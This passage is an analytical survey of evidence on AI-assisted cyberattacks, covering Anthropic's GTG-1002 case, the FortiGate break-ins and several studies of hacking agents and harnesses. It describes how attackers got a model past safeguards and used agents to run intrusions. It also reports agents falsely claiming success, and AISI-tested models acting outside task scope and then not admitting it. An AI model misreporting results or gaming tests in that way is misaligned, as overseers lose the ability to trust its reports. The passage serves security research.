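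The agent wrote some of its own attack code, including an exploit for a flaw it had found in one target. Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques, so the exploit was apparently new code for a familiar kind of flaw. Anthropic concludes that attackers increasingly gain their abilities by combining ordinary tools, and that the method could therefore spread quickly.

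### False findings and human approval

Claude's reports to the operators were often wrong. Some listed credentials that did not work, and others presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham added that the model sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic calls these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

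A false credential is much easier to catch than a public document reported as secret. A harness can test a credential automatically by trying to log in with it, but recognising that the document is already public takes some knowledge of the target. Anthropic gives no error rate, so it is impossible to tell how much of the operators' time savings went to checking the agent's work.

They also had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the choice of what data to take. Graham presented these approvals as a limitation of the campaign. The approvals may also have been a precaution, since spies who want to avoid detection have good reason to approve an attack on a government agency themselves, even if the agent could continue alone. Anthropic has not published anything showing how the agent would have performed without them.

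In its blog post, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". Experts cited in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought the company had played down the human role. Even if the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, as estimated, people chose every target and made the riskiest decisions, so the percentage understates the importance of their contribution.

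### The criticism of Anthropic's report

Anthropic's November 2025 report came without technical indicators, such as the attackers' domain names and the hashes of their files. Security companies often publish these, and other organisations can use them to search their own networks for signs of the same group. A security consultant who goes by Kostas T summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. Another specialist, djnn, objected that readers could verify very little of it, and that Anthropic had not said which tools the group used, what it stole or who was at risk. The Stack contrasted the report with one that did include indicators, published that October by the security company Volexity, about another group with suspected links to China.

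Anthropic had shared its indicators privately. Graham told the hearing that the recipients included other AI developers with which the company has agreements to exchange threat information. This helped those developers look for the group on their own systems, but it did not help hospitals or small businesses without such agreements.

Public indicators would have let outsiders test part of Anthropic's account. For example, a company that found the group's addresses in its logs could have confirmed an intrusion. To check the estimate that a model did 80 to 90% of the work, an independent investigator would need access to Anthropic's records of what the operators requested and what Claude did.

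MITRE has added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue, but the entry does not independently confirm Anthropic's account. It lists 26 techniques and cites the same reference for each, with details that match Anthropic's report. MITRE is slightly more cautious about who was responsible, describing the group as having a "likely China nexus". It also classifies the penetration-testing servers as infrastructure the attackers had compromised, although Anthropic said only that the machines were dedicated to penetration testing.

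Anthropic's original report gave no evidence for attributing the campaign to China. At the hearing, Graham cited the network the group used to hide its connections, its choice of targets, and operators who kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. The working pattern fits his conclusion, but someone trying to mislead investigators could imitate it. The technical evidence from the network may be stronger, but Anthropic hasn't published it.

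Some critics suspected a commercial or political motive. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Others told TechRadar that the report might be marketing. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta had released open-weight models. Anthropic has used the case in policy debates, as when Graham cited it while urging Congress to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. But the company disclosed unflattering facts about its product, namely that intruders had got past its safeguards and that the model had made repeated mistakes.

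CyberScoop reports a different objection from Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, who said the attackers' actions were already possible with existing tools. Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, argued that the important change was in orchestration, with one system coordinating the stages of an attack with little human involvement. He knew of the campaign from Anthropic's report, so he interprets it but adds no evidence that it happened as described.

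Beaumont and Coates could both be right, because even a familiar attack would need much less labour if an agent chose each step for hours at a time. Outsiders cannot check how reliably Claude made those choices.

### Why the number of techniques mattered little

Anthropic later compared the campaign with other misuse of its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE's catalogue and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of the threat posed by the person or group, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm.

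GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although the number of techniques it used was not exceptional. The group used 30, compared with a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a similar number and several low-risk accounts used more. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). Using an agent was also common, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

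Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's harness. GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on a Kali Linux machine and connected it to open-source penetration-testing tools, so the model could run the tools itself, use the results and move on to the next stage. MITRE's catalogue has categories for scanning a network and for using stolen credentials, but the researchers found none for an agent that decides how to combine these techniques.

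Their data support the claim that counting techniques is a poor way to identify dangerous attackers. The claim about the harness is weaker, because it rests largely on one group and on a score that already includes the model's contribution and the harm done. A group that delegates most of its work to a model and breaks into government agencies will score highly whether its success came from the harness, skilled operators or a large budget. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same harness to people with different levels of skill, or different harnesses to similarly skilled people.

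The kind of technique an account used was a somewhat better indicator of its risk than the number of techniques. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to move between machines inside a network, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Most of the others used models mainly to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software. GTG-1002 also had Claude do the work inside the victims' networks.

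The comparison also suggests that Anthropic has more evidence than it published in November 2025. Guru and colleagues list techniques for GTG-1002 that MITRE's entry omits, including logging in remotely through SSH and packaging stolen data into archives.

### Whether less skilled groups could do the same

Anthropic's report concludes that groups with less experience and less money may now be able to mount campaigns on this scale. Anthropic found that free tools were enough for most of the work and that an agent could operate them. But less skilled groups had already had access to free tools for decades, so the use of such tools here is little evidence of who could run such a campaign.

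GTG-1002 had much more than hacking tools. It built its own harness, controlled many Claude accounts and ran a network that hid where its connections came from. Its operators could review an agent's findings and approve an attack within minutes. Anthropic also found signs that other teams took over the access once the first intrusions were complete. Graham told Congress that the group had invested significant resources. He concluded that current models could help "dedicated, sophisticated groups", which was a narrower conclusion than the report's.

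If Anthropic's account is accurate, the campaign is fairly good evidence that an agent can save skilled attackers time. It is not direct evidence that an agent can replace skill, because this group was already skilled. A novice with the same harness might approve an attack based on a false finding, or fail to recognise when the agent had made a mistake.

Later groups can copy a harness instead of building their own, though. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and that free attack frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the harness. The 2026 report also includes technical indicators for several cases, which partly addresses the criticism of the 2025 report.

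Two of the new cases involve attackers who appear to have had far fewer resources. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone used Claude against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, credentials that let a program use a model at someone else's expense. The attacker took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The campaign also involved a custom scanner and an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw, which Claude helped to develop. Anthropic does not establish how much of this the attacker could have done without Claude.

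The other case involved a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations and included two undergraduates studying computing and communications. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Students can be poorly funded and still know a lot about hacking. Both cases make it more plausible that an agent can replace a large team, but nobody has shown that any operator in either case lacked skill.

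## The FortiGate break-ins of early 2026

FortiGate firewalls, made by the American company Fortinet, filter traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Many also act as gateways for a virtual private network (VPN), which employees use to log in from outside. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of these devices in over 55 countries. The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), written by Amazon threat researchers and published by the company's cloud division, AWS. The researchers believe the attacker was one person or a small group, wanted money, had no state backing and had low-to-medium technical ability. If they are right about the attacker's ability, this case is better evidence than the GTG-1002 campaign on whether AI can stand in for skill.

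Anthropic studied GTG-1002 using its own records of customers' requests to Claude, whereas AWS found the FortiGate attacker's working files on a server that anyone could read. The files included AI-written attack plans, victims' firewall configurations, source code and notes in Russian. An independent researcher examined an exposed server with more than 1,400 files from what appears to be the same campaign, according to CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries*.

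AWS published two of the attacker's internet addresses, so outsiders could check part of its account. The security company Team Cymru looked up one of them in its internet traffic records and found connections to FortiGate devices, as it reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*. This supports the claim that the attacker targeted these devices, but not the count of 600. AWS has a commercial interest, since it recommends several of its own security products in the same post, but it also says that basic precautions would have stopped the attacker.

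### Exposed login pages and reused passwords

The attacker scanned the internet for FortiGate management pages, which administrators use to control the firewalls, and tried commonly reused passwords on them. AWS saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The owners had left the management pages open to the internet, chosen weak passwords and not required a second factor.

A firewall's configuration file can be more useful to an intruder than the firewall itself, because it describes the internal network and holds administrators' credentials and VPN users' passwords in a recoverable form. The attacker downloaded these files, extracted the passwords with scripts and logged in to the internal networks through the VPN. CyberInsider describes one intrusion, at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region, in which a firewall configuration yielded working credentials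 for Active Directory, the Microsoft system many organisations use to manage accounts.

Inside the networks, the attacker used free tools, namely the port scanner gogo, the vulnerability scanner Nuclei, and well-known programs for stealing Windows credentials. At several organisations they copied the password hashes of every account in Active Directory. Windows networks sometimes accept a stolen hash in place of the password, so an intruder may not need to crack it. The attacker also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this because a victim that can restore its files has less reason to pay. AWS does not report that the attacker deployed ransomware.

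The figure of 600 therefore covers only the first and easiest stage. It counts devices, some of which belonged to the same organisation or to a company that ran networks for others. AWS says the attacker took over Active Directory at "multiple" organisations but does not say how many.

### What the AI services supplied

AWS found that the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers, but did not name them. CyberInsider reported that the models were DeepSeek and Claude. The attacker used one service to write most of the tools and plans, and another for help moving through a particular network.

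| Stage | What AI supplied | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and entering firewalls | Scripts to coordinate mass scanning | Passwords alone could not open accounts that needed a second factor |
| Reading stolen configurations | Scripts to extract and sort the credentials | No particular failure reported |
| Mapping internal networks | A program that ran the free scanners and ranked the results | The program broke on unusual input |
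| Taking over accounts and servers | Step-by-step plans and commands | The attacker struggled when a network differed from the plan |

The plans included time estimates, expected success rates and prioritized tasks, and some cited academic research on AI hacking agents. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including machine names and working credentials, and asked how to reach the systems that the attacker had not been able to enter.

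AWS attributes the scripts to AI because of their style. The comments merely repeated function names, and more effort had gone into formatting than into making the code work well. These are reasonable clues but not proof, since people write bad code too. The attack plans and saved prompts on the exposed server are better evidence that a model did much of the work.

Nick Harris, a security chief quoted in *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026), objected that the result was "standard automation via custom tooling" and not an AI-generated attack. He is largely right about the programs that ran, because once a model has written a scanning script, the script can run without it. But somebody still had to write the script, and Harris worried that AI was reducing the skill required.

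### The targets the attacker abandoned

The attacker tried to exploit several published flaws in victims' internal systems and mostly failed. They wrote in their notes that services had been patched, that the necessary ports were closed, or that a flaw did not affect the version in use. In a final assessment of one victim, they described its key systems as "well-protected". According to AWS, they generally moved on from such networks to easier ones.

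AWS concludes that the attacker had little technical depth and relied on efficiency and scale. The attacker's decision to move on from harder targets is weak evidence for that by itself, because a skilled gang might have done the same. A patched server stops anyone who relies on published flaws, however skilled, and a criminal with hundreds of other networks to try has no financial reason to persist.

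Attacks that might still have worked provide better evidence. In those cases, the attacker could not compile exploits that needed adapting, find out why an attempt had failed, or think of another approach when the usual one did not work. The attacker had AI help throughout, so these failures show the limits of the person and the models together. A model could produce correct commands for the expected situation, but when an attack went wrong, this attacker could not reliably use the model to fix it and got stuck at much the same point as script kiddies using Metasploit.

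The break-ins might have got further with stronger models or a better harness. An agent that runs a command and reads the error message itself has a chance to correct the mistake, while a person who does not understand the error may not know what to ask.

### How much the AI did on its own

According to AWS, a person ran the FortiGate campaign and used AI as a developer, planner and assistant. By this account, the attacker mostly asked a model for plans, read them and ran the commands, rather than letting an autonomous agent choose and run them.

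Files on the exposed server suggest that some of the work went further. In December 2025 the attacker was using HexStrike, a public program that connects models to hacking tools. Williams reports that within eight weeks the attacker had replaced it with their own system, ARXON, which sent information about a victim's network to DeepSeek and Claude and collected the attack plans the models produced. A settings file also gave a Claude coding agent advance permission to run Metasploit, Hashcat, a tool that steals stored credentials and two that run commands on other machines.

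That file shows what the agent was allowed to do, but not how often it used the permission or how long it worked before the attacker stepped in. Team Cymru reported that the server at one of the addresses AWS published was running CyberStrikeAI, a free attack framework that its developer says combines more than 100 security tools. This confirms that the attacker had an agent framework available, but not that the framework broke into anything.

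CHECKER2, another of the attacker's custom tools, did much of the unattended work. It was an ordinary program that took stolen configurations, tried the VPN connections in parallel and scanned the networks behind them, without needing a model to make decisions. Its logs cover 2,516 targets in 106 countries, according to CyberInsider. Models then analysed the results.

On the published evidence, AI acted less autonomously in the FortiGate break-ins than in the GTG-1002 case, where Anthropic described an agent that worked for hours at a time between human approvals. The FortiGate attacker had the means to let an agent run tools unsupervised, but investigators' strongest evidence is of a person using AI to write programs and plan each stage.

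### Whether scripts could have done the first stage

Ordinary scripts could almost certainly have found the firewalls and tried the passwords. A scanner can identify a management page by its response, and a login script needs only lists of addresses and passwords. Neither task takes judgement once someone has written the program. In 2013, the ZMap researchers wrote their probe for vulnerable household devices in about four hours. The 600 break-ins took place over 39 days, which is only about 15 a day.

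Rik Turner, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Williams that generative AI helps with guessing because it can change one digit in a password much faster than before. But password crackers already have rules that make such changes automatically, and at a login page the server limits the speed of guessing anyway.

Ordinary software can do much of this, as a larger campaign against the same devices shows. Researchers discovered that campaign, FortiBleed, in June 2026, when another Russian-speaking operation left its own server open. In October the FBI and the Secret Service put the number of compromised FortiGate devices at more than 86,000 in 194 countries (Greig, 2026, *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*). The attackers scanned for targets with standard tools, then used 16 lists of likely credentials and a program that could run up to 25,000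 login attempts in parallel (SC Media, *FortiBleed campaign steals 110M credentials from FortiGate targets*). The researcher who found the server counted about 1.16 billion attempts against 320,777 FortiGate targets (IT Masters Mag, *FortiBleed, filtración masiva de credenciales Fortinet*), or roughly 3,600 per target.

FortiBleed's operators also used AI, which makes the comparison imperfect. Help Net Security's *What the Fortibleed campaign means for organizations running FortiGate firewalls* (2026) describes an AI penetration-testing agent called CyberStrike that helped with reconnaissance and with the firewalls' management pages. SC Media more cautiously infers from the title of an output file that the agent assisted with some steps. The operation also had more people and money. Greig reports more than 20 affiliates with defined roles, and the attackers cracked hashes on a cluster of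 45 graphics cards. Fortinet says that some of the credentials came from earlier incidents, so new guessing does not account for all of them.

The two campaigns might be connected. FortiBleed had begun by February 2026, and reports of both mention a firewall account called "Technical_support". But two groups could easily have chosen that name independently, and the overlap does not establish that the same people were involved.

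Thieves had stolen FortiGate configurations in bulk before. More than 15,000 leaked in 2025, although those thieves had used software flaws, as Help Net Security's *74,000 Fortinet firewall credentials exposed in FortiBleed data leak* (2026) notes. AI probably made the first stage quicker to set up for the attacker of early 2026, but it is hard to argue that AI made that stage possible, since AWS judged that the attacker could run standard tools and automate routine tasks.

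### Whether the scale once needed a team

AWS says the attacker reached a scale that would previously have required "a significantly larger and more skilled team". It bases this mainly on the number and variety of custom programs on the server, which would normally suggest a well-funded group of developers. *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, by the incident response company Arete, reaches a similar conclusion, but it relies on AWS's findings and so adds more opinion than new evidence.

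The amount of code is a poor measure of the labour saved. Some of it was for dashboards and formatting, it broke easily, and free tools did the most difficult parts of the work. A few attackers can also have many victims. At ten minutes per target, one person would need about 420 hours, or more than ten working weeks, to get through the 2,516 targets in the CHECKER2 logs. A script removes most of those hours, and one competent programmer could have written it before language models existed.

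The claim about skill is better supported. The attacker apparently couldn't have built the whole system quickly without AI, and would have had to learn how, hire someone or settle for a simpler operation. With AI, they had working tools within weeks. But AWS could only infer the attacker's unaided ability from their notes, their code and their carelessness with the server. The carelessness is weak evidence of low skill, because the much larger FortiBleed group made the same mistake.

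Access to tools, one of the four barriers, had stopped being an obstacle long before the break-ins, and nearly everything the attacker used inside the networks was free. AI lowered the time barrier the most, because programs it wrote handled thousands of targets and models drafted plans that a person would otherwise have had to research. It lowered the skill barrier only partly. The attacker could get scripts and correct commands for routine attacks on poorly protected networks, but still needed expertise to diagnose a failure or get into a well-maintained network.

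AWS does not say what the attacker paid to run the operation or whether the accounts were stolen, as the French-speaking hacktivist's API keys were. It also does not explain how the attacker got commercial models to help with break-ins, although one request included a victim's working credentials.

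## Tests of agents against novices and professional testers

Researchers can give people the same hacking tasks with and without AI, a comparison nobody could make for the FortiGate attacker. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, did this in a trial that ended in January 2026. Almost nobody finished the harder tasks, even with a chatbot's help. A few months later, RAND gave the same tasks to an agent, which solved them all.

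### RAND's trial and retest

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 157 participants, from novices to people with technical backgrounds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial. Half the participants could consult leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Participants had eight hours to work on three chains of capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking tasks in which a participant proves success by finding a hidden piece of text. Each chain covered an attack from beginning to end.

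AI access made no statistically significant difference to how many people finished a chain. The result for novices on the easiest chain is still suggestive, because the share who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI, compared with 5 points higher for technical participants. Each half of the trial had fewer than 80 people, divided into skill groups, so the gap among novices could be due to chance or to a real effect that the trial was too small to confirm. Novices who completed a challenge were also 2.2 times as fast with AI, but that difference was not significant either.

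The models helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave beginners some basic skills and motivation to continue, but didn't make them much better at the later tasks. Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-up questions.

IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not in a contest run by the training company Hack The Box. Experienced teams got much more done with agents, while less skilled teams did worse. Hack The Box analysed its own event, and the teams with agents may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI. Still, the result is plausible, since people who can't recognise a bad suggestion may spend hours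 following it.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) describes a retest that gave RAND's exercises to Claude Code, running on Anthropic's models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The researchers wrote simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a program hung.

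The researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve exercises that defeated technically trained people in 2025. They inferred this from running the agent themselves. The inference is fairly safe for these exercises because the operator had little to do, but a novice would still have to notice that a program had hung and know how to restart it.

An agent running on one model also saved time and money by using traces that a different model had left on the target in an earlier attempt. Its time and cost are therefore a poor measure of how it would have done on a fresh target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the same could happen outside a laboratory if an agent found a system that an earlier intruder had broken into and the owner had only partly cleaned up. Investigators would then find it harder to work out who had done what.

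The retest used newer models, which ran the tools themselves, whereas the chatbots in the trial had only given advice. A person in the trial had to understand the advice, act on it and describe the result to the chatbot, and could make a mistake at each step. The retest removed nearly all of that work. RAND's comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from access to tools. To find out, researchers would have to run the 2025 models in Claude Code, or give new participants the 2026 models as chatbots.

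When the trial's participants were consulting chatbots in the autumn of 2025, GTG-1002 had already used Claude Code against real organisations. The trial measured what a typical user could do with AI at the time, but skilled attackers were already using it more effectively.

### Ten professionals and a university network

RAND's exercises had known solutions. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a live network, where nobody knew in advance what flaws there were to find. The network had about 8,000 machines and belonged to the computer science department of a large research university, which scanned it for flaws every month and had strict rules on patching.

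The researchers paid ten professional penetration testers $2,000 each, gave them each a Kali Linux machine and an account with a student's access rights, and asked for at least ten hours of work. The agents got the same kind of machine. Six ran on existing harnesses, and the researchers built a seventh system, ARTEMIS, which they tested in two versions. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model splits the work into tasks and starts a separate agent for each one, with instructions written for that task. Another component tries to reproduce every finding before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS also takes notes, summarises its progress and restarts with a cleared memory, so it can work for much longer than the other agents. It ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only what it found in the first ten.

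Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity. A tester who exploited a flaw got D + E difficulty points, where D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw and E is the difficulty of exploiting it. A tester who only confirmed that the flaw was present got D − 0.2E. For example, if a flaw had D = 3 and E = 5, a tester got 8 difficulty points for exploiting it or 2 for only confirming it. Severity added from 1 point for a minor finding to 8 for a critical one.

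| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

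The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. Its rank depends little on the scoring formula, since it also came second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings. But the researchers designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring, and they acknowledge that the sample was too small for reliable statistical tests.

ARTEMIS raised many more false alarms than the professionals did. Seven of the 22 findings from its two versions were invalid, compared with 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which anyone viewing the page in a browser would have seen. Claude made the same kind of mistake in the GTG-1002 campaign, where the operators had to check its reports of working credentials.

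ARTEMIS also had trouble with anything that required a mouse. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote-control page, but ARTEMIS reported only minor faults in the same page. Working without a browser helped in another case, when both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers refused to open its page. The professionals who tried that server gave up. ARTEMIS could also pursue several leads at once, with up to eight agents running in parallel, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

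Lin and colleagues put the cost of a professional at about $60 an hour and that of the agent running on GPT-5 at $18, but this version beat only five of the ten professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour. Neither figure for the agent includes the cost of the researcher who watched every session and could stop it. An intruder might work without a supervisor, and could run an agent at night or start ten of them.

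The other agents stopped early. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, declared itself finished in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, a research harness, did so in under two hours. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern with Claude in a June 2025 contest between about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

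Claude Code and MAPTA, another research harness, refused the work. ARTEMIS used some of the same models and had no refusals, so whether a model will help with an attack depends partly on its harness and instructions.

### The same model in different harnesses

GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent on the university network. The model was the same each time, so the harness made a large difference, although with so few runs some of it may have been luck. The harness hardly mattered on Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag exercises, where GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent. Judged by those exercises alone, the two systems would have seemed about equally dangerous.

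Incalmo, a harness from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, produced an even larger difference. Singer, Lucas and colleagues built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines, all with published flaws (*Incalmo*, 2025). One is based on the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, where intruders entered through two web servers, found passwords stored in plain text and used them to copy data from 48 databases. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a command line and instructions written with an expert's help, it reached at least one important machine or file in 3 of the 40 networks. With Incalmo, the same model did so in 37.

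With only a command line, the model wrote every command itself and made many mistakes, such as pursuing irrelevant tasks, getting commands wrong and filling its memory with output. With Incalmo, the model only chooses the next broad task, such as scanning a network or copying data from a machine. Programs written by specialists carry out the task with reliable tools. Other programs map the network, work out possible routes through it and keep control of captured machines.

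Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Singer and colleagues also found that smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3.5, succeeded in most of the networks with the harness. Neither the ready-made programs nor the language model was enough on its own. MITRE's Caldera, an attack program with a library of more than 1,000 actions but no language model, made almost no progress on the ten networks where they tested it.

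Incalmo found nothing on the university network. Lin and colleagues, who ran it with GPT-5, say it got stuck in early reconnaissance because of its fixed list of tasks. Incalmo's developers had also built the 40 networks, and a harness can do much better on its developers' own test than elsewhere. Real networks vary a great deal, so the 37 out of 40 probably overstates what an attacker could expect from it.

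For short tasks, harnesses matter less as models improve. Deng and colleagues ran five harnesses on the same 104 web exercises. Completion rates ranged from 27% to 39% with the older GPT-4o and from 40% to 49% with GPT-5. Many of the harnesses contained workarounds for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as a short memory. Better tools and documentation fixed 68% of the failures on tasks that needed only one to three steps. But on a simulated company network that required five to ten steps, 79% of the failures persisted even with better tools, because the agents had lost track of what they knew or chosen the wrong path.

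Free attack frameworks also differ from one another. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, all running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 published web flaws. Investigators linked two of the five, HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI, to the FortiGate attacker. The researchers first asked each framework to identify the flaw. If it failed, they told it what the flaw was and asked it to carry out the attack.

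Their main conclusion is that agents find only about half of the flaws on their own but can exploit up to 90% once they know what to look for. These two numbers come from different conditions, however. The 90% is the best result with a knowledge base that the researchers had supplied, which contained tested examples of attacks, and the 50% is the result without one. The fairer comparison is between the same conditions:

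| Condition | Flaws identified, of 50 | Flaws exploited, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge base | 24 to 29 | 24 to 33 |
| With the knowledge base | 42 to 45 | 31 to 45 |

Without the knowledge base, finding a flaw was only slightly harder than exploiting it, and with the knowledge base it was easier. The knowledge base made a much larger difference to the results than the choice of task did. This could help attackers, because an agent with internet access might find similar examples without anyone preparing a collection. With the knowledge base, the best framework exploited 45 of the flaws and the worst 31, even though they used the same model.

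Tests of ARTEMIS provide better evidence that spotting a flaw can be harder than exploiting it. Lin and colleagues chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints of varying detail. With these hints, it found each flaw at least once. It could carry out the attacks, but without a hint it had not recognised where they would work.

These experiments make it very likely that the newer models and the agent harness both contributed to RAND's result. An agent harness lets a model do work that a chatbot can only describe. But Sonnet 4 with a plain command line failed in 37 of Incalmo's 40 networks, so tool access helps little without a good enough model or harness. On short exercises like most capture-the-flag tasks, the newer models probably mattered more than the details of Claude Code.

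### How agents find the flag

A capture-the-flag exercise counts as solved when the agent submits the right piece of text. The agent may have broken into the system to get it, but it may also have found it in an unprotected file, remembered it from a published solution or guessed it.

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined the records of 1,435 attempts at 240 exercises from four public collections. The attempts were made by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each labelled every step of each attempt. The researchers then checked whether the agent had exploited the target before the flag appeared. It had done so for only 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the collection. Security researchers checked a sample of 92 attempts and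 agreed with about nine in ten of the labels.

The models obtained some of the remaining flags legitimately. In 127 cases, the flag appeared only in the model's own reasoning. People who examined these cases judged that the model had worked out the answer in 115 of them and recalled the flag from its training in nine. Most of the other doubtful flags came from the target, without any sign of a real attack, which suggests that the exercise was easier than its designers had intended. When the researchers counted only flags with a demonstrated attack, every model's score fell by 17% to 23%, and the ranking of the models changed.

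Published solutions inflate scores too. Milner and colleagues cite a comparison in which agents solved 14.4% of the exercises in a widely used public collection but only 6.3% of those in live contests, for which no solutions existed yet. When the agents could search the web, their score nearly doubled, and some of the flags they submitted came from other people's write-ups. Attackers would search the web too, and instructions for a published flaw often help against a company's network, but write-ups of practice exercises don't.

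Agents also break the rules of a test without anyone asking them to. AISI found that every model it examined took actions outside the scope of a task, such as exploiting the test environment instead of the intended target. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with restricted access, to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not clearly do this more often. When AISI asked the models what they had done, they often did not admit it, so a tester who relies on an agent's own account of its success may overestimate its skill.

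### AISI's 32-step attack

AISI uses longer tests to measure the strongest models. Its simulated company network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four subnets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack. The agent starts inside the network but has no credentials, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches its goal. It is unlikely to finish by luck or by stumbling on a piece of text.

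AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this network, with a limit of 10 million tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. With a higher token limit, the best single run reached step 22.

By May 2026, two models had completed all 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a new version of Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

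Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models precisely. If they were equally good, a gap as large as 6 to 3 would still appear more than a third of the time. In an earlier round, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. But both models can sometimes complete a long attack, which no model could do in February.

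Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens also increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. This took no extra skill, only money for a longer run, so among the four barriers, money can partly replace skill. A run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, though the model did not finish the attack. At Lin and colleagues' rate, 20 hours of a professional's time would cost about $1,200.

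AISI's shorter tasks have become too easy to measure what the newest models can do. AISI rates each task by how long it takes a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the figure had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Those tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so AISI could not determine the model's limit.

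### Open-weight models

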